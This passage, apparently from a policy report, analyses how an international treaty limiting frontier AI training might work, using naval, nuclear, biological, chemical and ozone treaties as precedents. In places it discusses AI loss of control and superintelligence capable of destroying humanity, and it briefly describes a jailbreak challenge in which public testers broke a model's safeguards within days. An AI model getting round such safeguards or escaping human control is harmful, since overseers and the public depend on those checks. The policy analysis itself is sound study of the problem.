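The naval treaty contradicts the spirit of the claim. Britain, the world's leading naval power for more than a century, agreed to let the United States match it, and Japan accepted limits on its own development. Mahmood could answer that this was a five-power treaty, and that Britain and Japan both signed because they feared losing a race. That answer is fair, but if it is enough to say that the weaker side thought it could not win, his exception lets almost any unequal treaty fit the rule.

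SALT I supports his argument more than its unequal limits might suggest. The Soviet Union could keep about 50% more land-based launchers than the United States and had a higher ceiling for missiles on submarines. However, the agreement did not limit bombers or the number of warheads on each missile, and American missiles had begun to carry several, so the unequal totals were part of a rough overall balance. Even so, many American senators disliked them, and Congress asked the president not to accept lower limits than the Soviet Union's in any future treaty. SALT II therefore set equal ceilings.

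The Non-Proliferation Treaty is the clearest evidence that a treaty favouring the leading states can last, since it is openly unequal and has survived for more than half a century. But its two chief sponsors, the United States and the Soviet Union, were close enough in strength to need each other's cooperation. Cameron (2020) argues in *What History Can Teach* that both used arms control to contain challenges to their joint dominance.

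For a treaty to last, the states that have to enforce it against each other need roughly comparable power, or the weaker of them must believe that it would lose a race. The treaty can last even if those states are far more powerful than everyone else. Some American policymakers want to extend the US lead over China before negotiating. That could produce a treaty, as American shipbuilding did with the Washington Naval Treaty in 1922, but China, like Japan, would have reason to leave once it thought it could do better outside the treaty. A treaty that lasted as long as the naval one might still be very useful.

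### The resentment that unequal terms produce

Governments objected to the nuclear treaty's terms from the beginning. Argentina's representatives called the treaty "the disarmament of the disarmed", according to the Arms Control Association's *THE NPT AT 50*. Franz Josef Strauss, a West German minister, compared it to the Treaty of Versailles, and American Affairs reports that Konrad Adenauer, the former chancellor, likened it to a Second World War Allied plan to strip Germany of its industry. West Germany joined only after obtaining concessions.

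The complaint has grown stronger with time because the two sides have different obligations. Countries without nuclear weapons must immediately give up the option of building them, and inspectors check that they have done so, while the five nuclear powers only have to negotiate disarmament, with no deadline. *The Nuclear Club*, a history of the treaty, describes the exchange as legitimacy under international law, which the five received at once, in return for efforts to reduce and eventually eliminate their weapons.

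Countries that stayed outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty have sometimes done better than those that complied with it. India tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and ten years later the United States persuaded the main suppliers of nuclear technology to exempt it from their rule against trading with countries that refuse full inspections. The exemption made strategic sense for the United States, but every treaty member could see that the penalty for refusing to join was negotiable.

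This frustration led to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. Governments including Austria, Ireland and Mexico spent several years building support for a ban that would apply equally to all countries, and 122 countries voted for the text at the UN in July 2017. The treaty entered into force in January 2021 and has more than 70 members. No nuclear-armed state or NATO member has joined, so the ban has not removed any warheads. Its supporters hope it will make nuclear weapons less acceptable over time, as earlier bans did for other weapons.

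No state left the Non-Proliferation Treaty to join the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. States that resent the Non-Proliferation Treaty have shown it in other ways, chiefly by refusing new obligations. Brazil, for example, has declined the more intrusive inspections of the Additional Protocol, and its 2008 defence strategy ruled out further restrictions until the nuclear powers made progress on disarmament. Brazil was also among six countries that criticised the nuclear powers' inflexibility after the 2026 conference.

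Members' refusal to update the rules would do more damage to an AI treaty than it does to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The nuclear rules remain useful without improvement because the physics of uranium has not changed since 1968, but a compute threshold would soon be obsolete if resentful members could block its revision. Leaving revisions to a technical body would avoid the deadlock, but lower-tier states would then have even less control over what they had agreed to.

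### Who would be in the upper tier

On Coe and Vaynman's theory, an AI freeze would need every state that could supply the lower tier to want to keep it behind. Those states now include at least the United States and China. A treaty that put China in the lower tier, as Belfield's plan would, would make the largest potential supplier the most determined opponent. China could publish models, or sell chips to and share methods with anyone the United States refused, and each of these would make the treaty harder to enforce.

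Putting both countries in the upper tier solves that problem only if they care more about stopping the spread than about winning customers. So far, both want other countries to build on their models, much as the superpowers in the 1950s still saw gains in sharing nuclear technology with friendly countries. Macdonald asked in 2017 whether China would share the American interest in colluding on nuclear weapons, as the Soviet Union had, and the same question applies to AI.

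A shared scare, such as an attack on both countries by someone using an exported model, might change their minds. Terrorists and runaway systems would threaten both governments, whereas France's bomb mainly annoyed the United States and China's mainly alarmed the Soviet Union, so the common interest would be stronger than the one Coe and Vaynman describe. But a government frightened enough of losing control of AI would have reason to restrain the upper tier as well, and would no longer ask for a freeze.

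### Whether a lead of months can be frozen

A naval ratio can be copied into a treaty on AI by giving each country a different ceiling on the compute of its largest training run. The value of the difference depends on how fast training methods improve. If both countries use equally good methods, train up to their ceilings and gain efficiency at the same rate, then:

*lag in years = log (leader's ceiling ÷ follower's ceiling) ÷ log (yearly efficiency gain)*

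If the ceilings were set at a ratio of 5:3 and efficiency grew threefold a year, the follower would be about five and a half months behind, slightly less than the present American lead over China. Preserving a seven-month lead would take a ratio of 1.9 to 1. To preserve the two-year lead that some American policymakers want, the United States would need a ceiling nine times as high as China's, or 36 times as high if efficiency grew sixfold a year. Both ratios are far larger than the one over which Japan ended a treaty, which was less than two to one.

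A treaty could in principle freeze the present gap between the two countries, but this might not be worth much. Both countries' AI would keep improving as their methods did, and the follower would gain every dangerous ability a few months after the leader. A country with five battleships to its rival's three keeps its advantage for as long as the ships last. A five-month lead in AI matters only if a country can do something decisive in five months, and that possibility would make the other country unwilling to sign.

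Copying and theft could shrink the lag further. States would also shift their effort to whatever the ceilings left out, as naval powers did with cruisers in the 1920s. In AI, that could mean developing better algorithms, using more computing power when a model answers questions, or building many specialised models instead of one large one.

The lower tier could also catch up quickly if it abandoned the treaty. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a case in which a country outside a treaty buys enough chips to catch up with its members. The fastest-built frontier data centre so far took around four months, and the fastest planned one of a gigawatt or more would take 12, compared with three or four years for a battleship. An AI freeze that relied on slow construction would therefore give its enforcers much less time than a battleship freeze, though controls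 on chip production would extend that time.

### What middle powers would be offered

The nuclear bargain gave many middle powers protection against the weapon they renounced. An AI treaty has no obvious equivalent, but the leading states could promise to help defend allies' hospitals, banks and power grids against AI-enabled attacks, and to give allies the best defensive tools as soon as they exist. Governments that doubt the United States would risk nuclear war for them may find this promise easier to believe, because keeping it would be far less dangerous for the United States.

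Access to models is the other likely inducement, but the supplier can withdraw it, as the United States showed in 2026 when it restricted foreign use of some of Anthropic's models. Chips installed in a country's own data centres, or shares in the companies that train the models, would be harder to take back, so providing them would leave the upper tier with less power to punish cheating.

South Korea shows how difficult the bargain could become. Belfield's chip controls need its help, but it already doubts the American protection it received for giving up nuclear weapons, and it would now have to give up frontier training for another American promise. It could demand large concessions or a place in the upper tier. If it joined that tier, Japan, France and India could argue for a place too.

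More countries may also resist limits on AI than resisted limits on nuclear weapons. Most governments in the 1960s saw little use for a bomb unless a neighbour had one. Many governments want advanced AI whatever their neighbours do, and would forgo developing it only if the treaty left them enough of the benefit. A high training threshold would help because few countries could afford to train above it, but those few would tend to have the most bargaining power.

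### Whether firms must be bound as well as states

Governments owned the nuclear arsenals, but private companies train most frontier models, so an AI treaty would need every member to control firms on its territory, including foreign subsidiaries and rented data centres. The Washington treaty is a useful precedent because it dealt with private shipyards that built warships for foreign customers. Article XV applied the treaty's limits on size and guns to any warship built in a member's territory for a non-member, and Article XVI required the member to tell the other members about the contract.

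A limit on the size of each training run lets every company in the upper tier train up to it, and a country may learn more from several large runs than from one. A limit on a country's total training compute would be harder to apply, because its government would have to decide how much OpenAI, Google or a new company could use. Existing companies would press for shares based on past use, which would preserve their lead over new companies just as the treaty would preserve the leading states' lead over other countries.

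A freeze would protect the leading AI companies from new competitors, but it would also stop them from building the products with which they hope to recover their spending. According to Mahmood, a leaked filing for Anthropic's planned share sale showed an operating loss of $8 billion in 2025. Companies in that position might welcome a limit that binds all their rivals, including foreign ones, and fight one that leaves any of them out. They would have far more influence over whether a treaty survived than shipbuilders had in the 1920s, because they would have most of the expertise needed to judge the technology.

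### What would show that a freeze can hold

The collusion theory can be tested early, without a treaty. To pass, the United States and China would both have to refuse chips or model parameters to a third country that at least one of them wanted as a customer, and keep refusing after that country offered something valuable in return. Parallel restrictions that the two countries impose on each other would not count, because neither gives up a friendly relationship.

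The clearest test of whether a treaty would last would come when the disadvantaged side became able to exceed its limit. Japan kept to its battleship ratio in the 1920s, but it could not afford to build more, so its compliance revealed little about its intentions. Chinese compliance would likewise be weak evidence while China lacked the chips for larger training runs. If Chinese factories could supply those chips and China still kept to a lower ceiling for several years, the freeze would have passed a test that the naval treaty failed.

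A fixed term of perhaps five years would test whether the treaty satisfied the lower tier, because its members would have to decide repeatedly whether the compensation was worth the restriction. The nuclear treaty's members made that decision only once, in 1995. Renewal votes would be most convincing if a country that declined to renew could keep the chips it already had. Otherwise, nobody could tell whether members had renewed because they were satisfied or because they were afraid, and the upper tier might not find out until its threats stopped working.

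## Whether equal bans on useful technologies hold

An equal ban gives no member a lower status to resent, but it can still fail if members want the banned technology badly enough. The biological and chemical weapons conventions are the closest precedents for a total prohibition on frontier training. Both forbid every party to make these weapons but let hospitals, farms and factories keep using much of the same equipment and many of the same materials.

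### A ban defined by purpose

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and has 189 parties, according to UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention*. Article I prohibits biological agents and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes, rather than listing forbidden germs. A vaccine laboratory may keep a little anthrax, but no peaceful purpose would justify a government holding tonnes of it. The rule also covers organisms that nobody had imagined in 1972, including any that scientists now design with AI.

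The drawback is that purpose is hard to prove. *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025) says the central difficulty is that biologists can use the same equipment and processes to make a medicine or a weapon, so an observer can't immediately tell which they are making. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspection body to check. Governments send one another voluntary reports, and a government that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto action.

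The Soviet Union helped negotiate the convention and then broke it. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes, some of which did make medicines. The wider programme employed tens of thousands of people and turned anthrax, plague and smallpox into weapons. In 1979 a military plant in Sverdlovsk accidentally released anthrax, killing at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and foreign experts argued about that explanation for years. Western governments learned the programme's size only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of the institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin later admitted the violation, as Finke notes.

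A government could hide a forbidden AI project in much the same way, inside companies with real customers. The disguise would be even better than Biopreparat's, because the forbidden model could itself be the product.

### Twenty-five years without an inspectorate

In 1995 the parties began negotiating a protocol that would have added compulsory declarations, visits and investigations. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that inspectors would not catch determined cheats but might learn the secrets of American companies and of the country's biodefence programme. The talks stopped, and some specialists now doubt that anyone can verify the convention at all, according to Fluegel.

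A review conference in 2022 set up a working group to try again. It covers seven topics, including compliance, and decides everything by consensus. Richard Guthrie, who reports on these meetings from Geneva, names Iran and Russia as the two delegations that had raised objections in recent sessions in *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2026). In August 2026, American negotiators also questioned the words "legally-binding" in the text on verification.

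Trump had seemed to want something stronger. In September 2025 he told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". This surprised specialists because the United States had opposed verification for more than two decades, according to The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed*. Fluegel found no further action by early December 2025 and reported that no expert expected AI alone to solve the problem.

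By late August 2026, delegates had agreed 93.5% of the working group's draft report, either formally or in private consultations, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). The talks are further from success than that figure suggests, because agreement on each paragraph lapses if the whole report fails, and the plan for verification is to create another working group to discuss it. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without a deal "the whole process risks imploding". The last session is due on 7 to 11 December 2026, before a review conference in 2027. The chair wants some measures to take effect at that conference, because they might otherwise have to wait until 2032.

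In the Geneva talks on biological weapons, importing countries want to challenge refusals to sell them biological equipment and materials, while exporting countries insist on deciding for themselves what to sell. CBW Events calls this probably the most challenging issue of all. An equal ban on AI training would probably produce the same dispute over chips, since the few countries that make them would still decide who could buy them.

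### A ban with lists and inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention entered into force in 1997 and has 193 parties. It also has a purpose rule, which covers every toxic chemical unless the owner intends it for a permitted use and holds it in a type and amount that suit that use. Its three schedules of chemicals determine what governments and companies must declare and what inspectors may routinely check.

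| Schedule | Examples | Use outside weapons | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sarin, mustard gas | Very little | Each country may hold one tonne in total, for research, medicine or protection |
| 2 | Thiodiglycol, an ingredient of mustard gas | Some, such as in inks | Plants above set amounts declare their work and accept inspections |
| 3 | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | Large, such as in plastics | Plants declare production above 30 tonnes a year, and inspectors may visit those above 200 tonnes |

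Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) visit about 240 industrial sites in a normal year. A party can also demand a challenge inspection anywhere on another party's territory. The accused government can cover equipment unrelated to the accusation, but it can't refuse the visit. Only a three-quarters majority of the OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection, and it must do so within 12 hours.

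The MIRI draft would make challenge inspections much harder to start than under the chemical convention, because the United States and China would both have to approve each one. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an alternative version from the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by two MIRI researchers, would require a simple majority of a 15-member council. But even under the chemical convention's strong rule, no government requested a challenge inspection in the first 25 years. Governments may fear being publicly wrong or facing a demand in return.

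The destruction of declared stockpiles is the convention's greatest success. Members declared more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons, most of it Russian or American. Both countries missed the final deadline of 2012, but Russia finished in 2017. The OPCW (2023) confirmed on 7 July that the United States had destroyed the last declared munition. According to a VOA editorial, this was the first time an international body had verified the destruction of an entire declared category of weapons of mass destruction. But inspectors could confirm only what governments had declared, and The Journal reports that some states are believed to have kept secret reserves.

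Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened air strikes. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries helped to remove and destroy. International investigators later concluded that Syrian forces had continued to use sarin and chlorine. Chlorine is not on any of the schedules because cities need it to clean their water, but using it as a weapon still broke the purpose rule.

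The Novichok nerve agents, which Soviet chemists developed in secret, were also missing from the schedules. In March 2018, just over five months after the OPCW had certified the destruction of Russia's declared stockpile, attackers used one against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in the English city of Salisbury. A British woman later died after her partner found a perfume bottle containing the discarded poison and gave it to her. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. Another Novichok agent nearly killed the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny in 2020.

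The purpose rule had always prohibited these agents, but their addition to the schedules did not take effect until June 2020, 27 months after Salisbury. If training efficiency tripled every year, the compute needed for a given AI ability would fall about twelvefold in that time. The If Anyone Builds It draft would therefore let the head of its agency change a compute threshold immediately. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

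### Why most governments complied

Low military value explains much of the restraint. When President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, the United States already had nuclear weapons, and germs were slow, dependent on the weather and liable to infect the attacker's own side. Chemical weapons work poorly against trained soldiers with masks and protective suits. The known violations fit this explanation because the weapons were still useful for the attackers' purposes. Syria used gas mainly against people without protection, and the Novichok attacks were assassination attempts.

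CBW Events credits the biological convention with a major part in keeping biological weapons from spreading as widely as commentators had feared. That may be right, but most governments might have avoided such an unreliable weapon anyway. An AI treaty could not count on the same reluctance, because a more capable model would be useful to almost every part of an army and almost every business.

Substitutes also make a ban easier to accept. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out chemicals that were damaging the ozone layer, even though manufacturers used them in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam. Chemical companies could develop and sell replacements, and poorer countries had about ten extra years to switch. For many users, existing AI models and specialised tools would be adequate substitutes for a new frontier model. An equal ban would also remove the need to match a rival's next model,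 which is one of the main reasons companies train new ones. But nobody has a substitute for abilities that only larger training runs can provide, such as doing a researcher's job, and investors are paying for those abilities.

Stigma supported the bans on chemical and biological weapons. Gas killed and blinded soldiers in the First World War, and the Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited the use of both kinds of weapon long before governments agreed to give them up. Even violators accept the norm in public. Syria and Russia denied using these weapons rather than claiming a right to use them. Superintelligence has had no victims, and most people know AI as a useful product. Campaigners may succeed in stigmatizing uncontrolled superintelligence, but stigmatizing a better chatbot or medical assistant would be much harder.

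Inspection made more difference to the chemical ban than to the biological one. It enabled the United States and Russia to destroy their weapons while watching each other do it, and it gave investigators laboratories and trained staff when attacks occurred. It did not prevent secret production. As in biology, permitted and forbidden AI training look alike, but AI training uses chips, which can be counted. An AI treaty could therefore have better inspections than the biological convention, at least for large training runs.

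The chemical industry could accept the line between forbidden and permitted uses because it had almost nothing to lose. Sarin has no commercial market, and the rules for more useful chemicals mostly require paperwork and occasional inspections. American chemical manufacturers supported ratification, and Congress passed a law in 1998 to apply the rules to companies. A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would prohibit the next main product of several of the world's most valuable companies. Neither weapons convention required an industry to give up anything comparable, so their record is weak evidence that governments would keep an equal ban on AI training. A higher threshold would reduce the loss but permit models that supporters of a prohibition consider dangerous.

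### Why "no superintelligence" is not enough

A treaty that copied the Biological Weapons Convention by prohibiting work intended to produce superintelligence would be difficult to apply, because developers improve general abilities for ordinary commercial reasons. The biological rule works partly because an excessive quantity of an agent is evidence of a harmful purpose, whereas a company can justify almost any amount of compute by citing customer demand.

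Intent is also the wrong test if someone might build superintelligence by accident. The If Anyone Builds It draft discusses the international ban on lasers "specifically designed" to blind people. That wording still allows someone to make such a device by accident, which is tolerable for lasers but not for superintelligence. The draft instead defines superintelligence by its effect, as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity, though inspectors could not safely wait for a demonstration of that capability.

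The draft therefore limits training compute instead, with a legal presumption that anyone who exceeds the limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. This reverses the burden of proof in the biological convention, under which the accuser has to show that someone lacks a peaceful justification. Arms control has used numerical limits before. In 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to test nuclear weapons underground above 150 kilotons, whatever the purpose of the test.

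Finke considers a third approach, restricting abilities directly. A treaty might prohibit models that can copy themselves without human help, carry out serious cyberattacks or do a large share of today's intellectual work. Such limits would match the danger better than limits on compute do, but nobody has tests that a determined developer couldn't cheat, and governments would disagree about which valuable abilities to allow.

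Three examples show where the rules give different results. The compute figures for the second and third are hypothetical.

| Model | Training compute | Ban on seeking superintelligence | Compute limits in the MIRI drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESM3, a 2024 model for designing proteins | Just over 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed | Forbidden without an exemption |
| A small model trained to help with hacking or virology | 9 × 10²¹ FLOP | Allowed | Allowed without notice |
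| An existing general model with heavy further training | 2 × 10²³ FLOP | Depends on what the developer intended | Forbidden without an exemption |

ESM3, a model trained on protein data, can't run a company or plan a war, so banning it would give up useful science for little protection against superintelligence. The If Anyone Builds It draft would let two-thirds of the council approve exemptions for fields such as medical technology, if the head of the agency considered them safe. But the ban would then depend again on what a model is for. Inspectors would have to check that a "protein model" was not also learning from ordinary text, and developers would have a reason to describe general models as scientific ones. Narrow models can be dangerous too. At the August 2026 talks on biological weapons, the chair pointed to recent reports of AI designing viruses not previously seen in nature.

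The small model passes both tests, although it may be the one most useful to a terrorist. Training a model with 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens would take 6 × (3 × 10⁹) × (5 × 10¹¹), or 9 × 10²¹ FLOP, just under the drafts' reporting threshold. Lowering the threshold enough to catch it would also cover many harmless university projects. The existing conventions prohibit governments from using such a model to make biological or chemical weapons, and national criminal law can do the same for individuals. An AI treaty could add a rule against training models for attacks, but a company that tests its own computer security needs many of the same hacking skills.

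A compute limit works best for further training of an existing model. DeepSeek made its R1 reasoning model by training an existing model mainly on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. A developer doing this could truthfully say that it wanted a better programming assistant, even if the result was also better at AI research. A numerical limit avoids the argument about motives. But the limit would have to apply to the total further training done on a model, whoever did it. Otherwise, a developer could split 2 × 10²³ FLOP into three runs, each below the 10²³ limit.

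The best arrangement is probably that of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which combines a broad ban based on purpose with numerical rules for inspectors. A ban based on purpose would make it illegal to pursue superintelligence even through an unexpected method that needed little compute, much as the convention made Novichok agents illegal before anyone listed them. But it would not help inspectors find the project, so they would still rely mostly on the compute limits.

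### When the violator shares the danger

In response to the problem of economic gain, Scher and colleagues argue that a superintelligence would also threaten a country that cheats. A country that secretly makes nerve gas, by contrast, can hope to use it only on others.

Whether this would deter a government depends on how likely it thinks it is to lose control. Call that probability *p*, the gain from a superintelligence it controlled *G*, and the loss from one it did not control *L*. If nobody else is cheating, building one looks worthwhile when:

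*(1 − p) × G > p × L, or p < G ÷ (G + L)*

A government would cheat if it put the risk below 10% when the loss is nine times the gain, or below 1% when the loss is 99 times the gain. Most AI researchers in the 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction below 10%, so a leader could cheat without ignoring expert opinion.

Suspicion makes cheating more attractive. Suppose the government thinks there is a probability *q* that a rival is secretly building a superintelligence with the same risk of losing control, and that a rival's success would cost it *D*. Assuming it would finish first if it cheated, it now compares:

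*(1 − p) × G − p × L > −q × [p × L + (1 − p) × D]*

If the loss is nine times the gain, *D* equals *G* and the rival has a 50% chance of cheating, the government would cheat at any risk below 25% instead of 10%. Obeying the treaty no longer keeps it safe, so it has less to lose by joining the race. The argument from shared danger therefore depends on inspections.

The Soviet government prepared smallpox as a weapon after proposing the worldwide campaign to eradicate it, even though the disease spreads from person to person and could have returned to Soviet cities. Soviet planners could hope that vaccines would protect their own side. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet biological weapons agency Biopreparat, later said that he had believed the Americans were running a secret programme too. A government could likewise assume that its own AI precautions would work and that its rivals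 were already cheating.

Even a government that believed superintelligence was uncontrollable might cheat a little. The treaty would forbid training far below the level known to be dangerous, so a run slightly above the limit could bring commercial or military benefits at very little risk to the country. The shared danger would come from many such runs over several years. A belief that superintelligence is uncontrollable would deter small violations only if governments also believed that the danger might begin just above the limit, or that one violation would lead rivals to abandon the limit too.

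Finke suggests that fear of nuclear war led governments to accept intrusive international inspections, and notes that President Kennedy reportedly put the chance of war in the Cuban Missile Crisis at one in three or higher. A government that feared superintelligence as much would admit inspectors to its own data centres in order to get them into its rivals'. Whether a government agreed to inspections would therefore be better evidence of what it believed about the danger than its speeches.

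## Joining, leaving and enforcing a treaty

A government that fears superintelligence may still prefer to leave the burden of preventing it to other countries, and no higher authority can make it sign a treaty or keep one. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, modelled treaties that countries would keep out of self-interest. In his models, such treaties achieve little when many countries share a problem, because each does better by letting the others solve it.

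Barrett (2008) argues in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that a treaty must attract members, make them comply and still require a substantial change in behaviour. Doing better at one of these often means doing worse at another. Russia joined the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases with a limit far above its actual emissions, so it didn't have to cut anything. Canada accepted a limit that did require cuts, and by 2005 its emissions were 30% above that limit. An AI treaty could likewise attract many signatures by setting a threshold that nobody planned to cross.

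### Persuading states to join

The Montreal Protocol on ozone-damaging chemicals solved this problem better than most treaties. It could enter into force only after at least eleven members, together accounting for two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it. Minimum-participation clauses like this protect the first countries to ratify from bearing the cost alone. Members also had to stop importing the chemicals from non-members in 1990 and stop exporting to them in 1993, unless a non-member could show that it was meeting the limits.

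A hypothetical example shows how the two rules work together. Suppose each of ten countries earns 1 unit from trade with each of the others, obeying the treaty costs a member 2 units, and members don't trade with non-members. If five others have joined, a country that joins them earns 5 units from trade and is left with 3 after the cost of obeying. If it stays out, it earns 4 from trade with the other outsiders. If six others have joined, joining is worth 4 and staying out only 3, so it joins, and the remaining countries have even more reason to follow. A clause that delays the treaty until seven countries have ratified it lets the first ones commit without taking a loss.

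Twenty-four countries negotiated the Montreal Protocol in 1987, and every member of the United Nations later ratified it, according to *Accounting for unintended consequences of resource policy*. The trade ban was one reason countries joined, and a fund for poorer countries' costs was another. China and India joined after the members agreed in 1990 to create the fund. *Learning from the Montreal Protocol to improve the global governance of antimicrobial resistance* (Nanyangwe-Moyo, Fezza and colleagues, 2024) counts equity among the main reasons for the protocol's success. The protocol was also an easy case. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* points out that the expected benefits exceeded the costs for most countries, and that some influential ones had reason to act even if others did not. Few governments believe that the benefits of limiting AI training would exceed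 the costs, or that they have reason to limit it alone.

A minimum-participation clause can also keep a treaty from taking effect. The 1996 nuclear test ban treaty can't enter into force until 44 named countries have ratified it, and nine of those ratifications, including those of the United States and China, are still missing. Clauses that require a set share of a total, such as emissions, give leverage to whichever countries are needed to reach it. After the United States rejected the Kyoto Protocol, Canada and Japan insisted on generous credit for their forests before they would ratify, which Barrett says weakened the agreement.

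An AI treaty's entry-into-force clause would have to name the United States and China, since neither is likely to stop without the other. Naming every country in the chip supply chain would give each of them a veto. Taiwan is a special case because most governments don't recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying its nuclear arrangement. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it accepts international inspections through an agreement with the IAEA and the United States.

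Restricting access to chips could serve the same purpose as Montreal's trade rules. Scher and colleagues would deny AI chips to non-members, though non-members could still rent monitored chips in member countries unless the members stopped that too. Even members would need American and Chinese approval to buy chip-making equipment, because a country might join, build its own factories and then leave. Few countries supply advanced chips, so a ban on sales would need far fewer members than in the ten-country example before it started to hurt non-members.

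Barrett warns that strong trade restrictions may not be credible. A seller that refuses to supply chips loses money, and the United States already makes exceptions to its own controls on China.

A country cut off by a chip ban would also fall behind only gradually, because chips usually last a few years, and it could look for another supplier in the meantime. No large alternative would exist unless China stayed out of the treaty, in which case Huawei could become one. McGuire forecast that Huawei would provide about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Even if that percentage doubled every year, Huawei would take between four and five years to match Nvidia. But it could immediately supply a few hundred chips, which is enough to break a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP.

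A tiered treaty can offer new members more than a prohibition can, because the upper tier keeps producing better models that it can share. A prohibition can offer chips only for running existing models and for small training runs, but it can assure a rival that the leader will stop too. A prohibition needs wider membership, because a capable outsider could defeat it but would only weaken a tiered treaty.

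### What a departing state keeps

Article X of the Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a member withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty have endangered its supreme interests. The member must give the other members and the UN Security Council three months' notice and explain those events, but no court or council has to agree with the explanation.

Only North Korea has used this clause. It gave notice in March 1993, after the IAEA demanded access to two suspected nuclear waste sites, and suspended its withdrawal one day before it was due to take effect. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving and claimed that it owed only the one remaining day of notice. Many governments never accepted that this withdrawal was legal, but North Korea kept the reactor and the plutonium it had produced as a member, and it tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. Scher and colleagues concede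 that the UN sanctions that followed did not stop the programme.

Iran may be the next state to leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Lawmakers submitted a withdrawal bill in September 2026 (Infobae, *El régimen de Irán acelera un proyecto en el Parlamento para abandonar*, 2026). In a statement, 130 lawmakers complained of "structural discrimination" and claimed that inspections had helped Iran's enemies choose their targets (Tehran Times, *130 Iranian lawmakers call for legal process to withdraw from NPT*). On 1 November, the foreign minister said that Iran remained a member and kept its commitments (Khatiri, *Iran considers leaving the nuclear non-proliferation treaty*, 2026). Governments could similarly complain that a register of data centres would help their enemies choose targets.

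### When the limits should end

Finke examined how eight earlier agreements handle termination, counting the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer and its Montreal Protocol as one.

| Agreement | Duration | Notice required to leave | Who has left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | At least until the end of 1936 | 2 years | Japan |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | 25 years, then extended indefinitely | 3 months | North Korea |
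| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Unlimited | 6 months | United States |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Unlimited | 3 months | Nobody |
| Vienna Convention, 1985, and Montreal Protocol, 1987 | No end date | 1 year, after the first 4 years | Nobody |
| START, 1991 | 15 years, with possible extensions | 6 months | Nobody |
| Paris Agreement, 2015 | No end date | 1 year, after the first 3 years | United States, twice |
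| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, 2017 | Unlimited | 12 months | Nobody |

None of these agreements includes conditions that would show it had achieved its purpose and end it for everyone. An AI treaty needs such conditions more than most treaties do, because many of its supporters want the limits to end once AI is safe enough. Finke uses "relaxation condition" to mean a condition in a treaty that loosens the treaty's limits once it is met.

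Finke proposes four tests for these conditions. Accuracy is whether meeting the condition means the risks are under control, even when companies are trying hard to satisfy it. Verifiability is whether all parties can agree that someone has met it. Preservation of sovereignty is how much freedom a government keeps to change its mind, and precedent is whether similar conditions have worked before. He ranks accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent, assuming that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s.

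| Condition for loosening or leaving | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Extraordinary events, as in Article X | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI development project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in safety research and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
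| Conditions agreed later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

These grades are Finke's own judgements, and some seem generous. He gives the absence of incidents a medium grade for accuracy, although he admits that a quiet period under the limits is weak evidence of what would happen without them. Someone who wanted to keep the limits could also cause incidents deliberately.

Progress in safety scores highest for accuracy but is hard to define. Governments could ask a council of experts to judge it, or list research problems that scientists must solve first. They could also require that a model withstand testers' attempts to make it produce harmful answers. Finke describes one such test, in which testers spent 3,000 hours without finding a method that worked on all ten forbidden requests. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days.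 A treaty that relied on the earlier test would have loosened its limits too soon.

Finke therefore recommends limits that last five years while a new organisation works out the conditions for loosening them. Those conditions would have to cover loss of control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on them after five years, they could extend the limits by two years or end the treaty. Governments would not have to define safety before they know enough, but one that wanted to resume training could reject every proposed condition, refuse the extension and wait for the limits to expire. Scher and colleagues avoid this problem by giving their agreement no end date.

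### Notice periods and breakout time

Finke would also let a party withdraw after extraordinary events, with four months' notice. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far also took four months. If an outsider started building one to catch up, a member that gave notice at once could therefore resume training in time to stay ahead. If no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

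Four months makes sense for a member reacting to an outsider, but not for members reacting to one of their own. The United States and China already have the data centres. For the countries left behind, what matters is breakout time, the time a state needs to gain the forbidden capability once it decides to break or leave the treaty:
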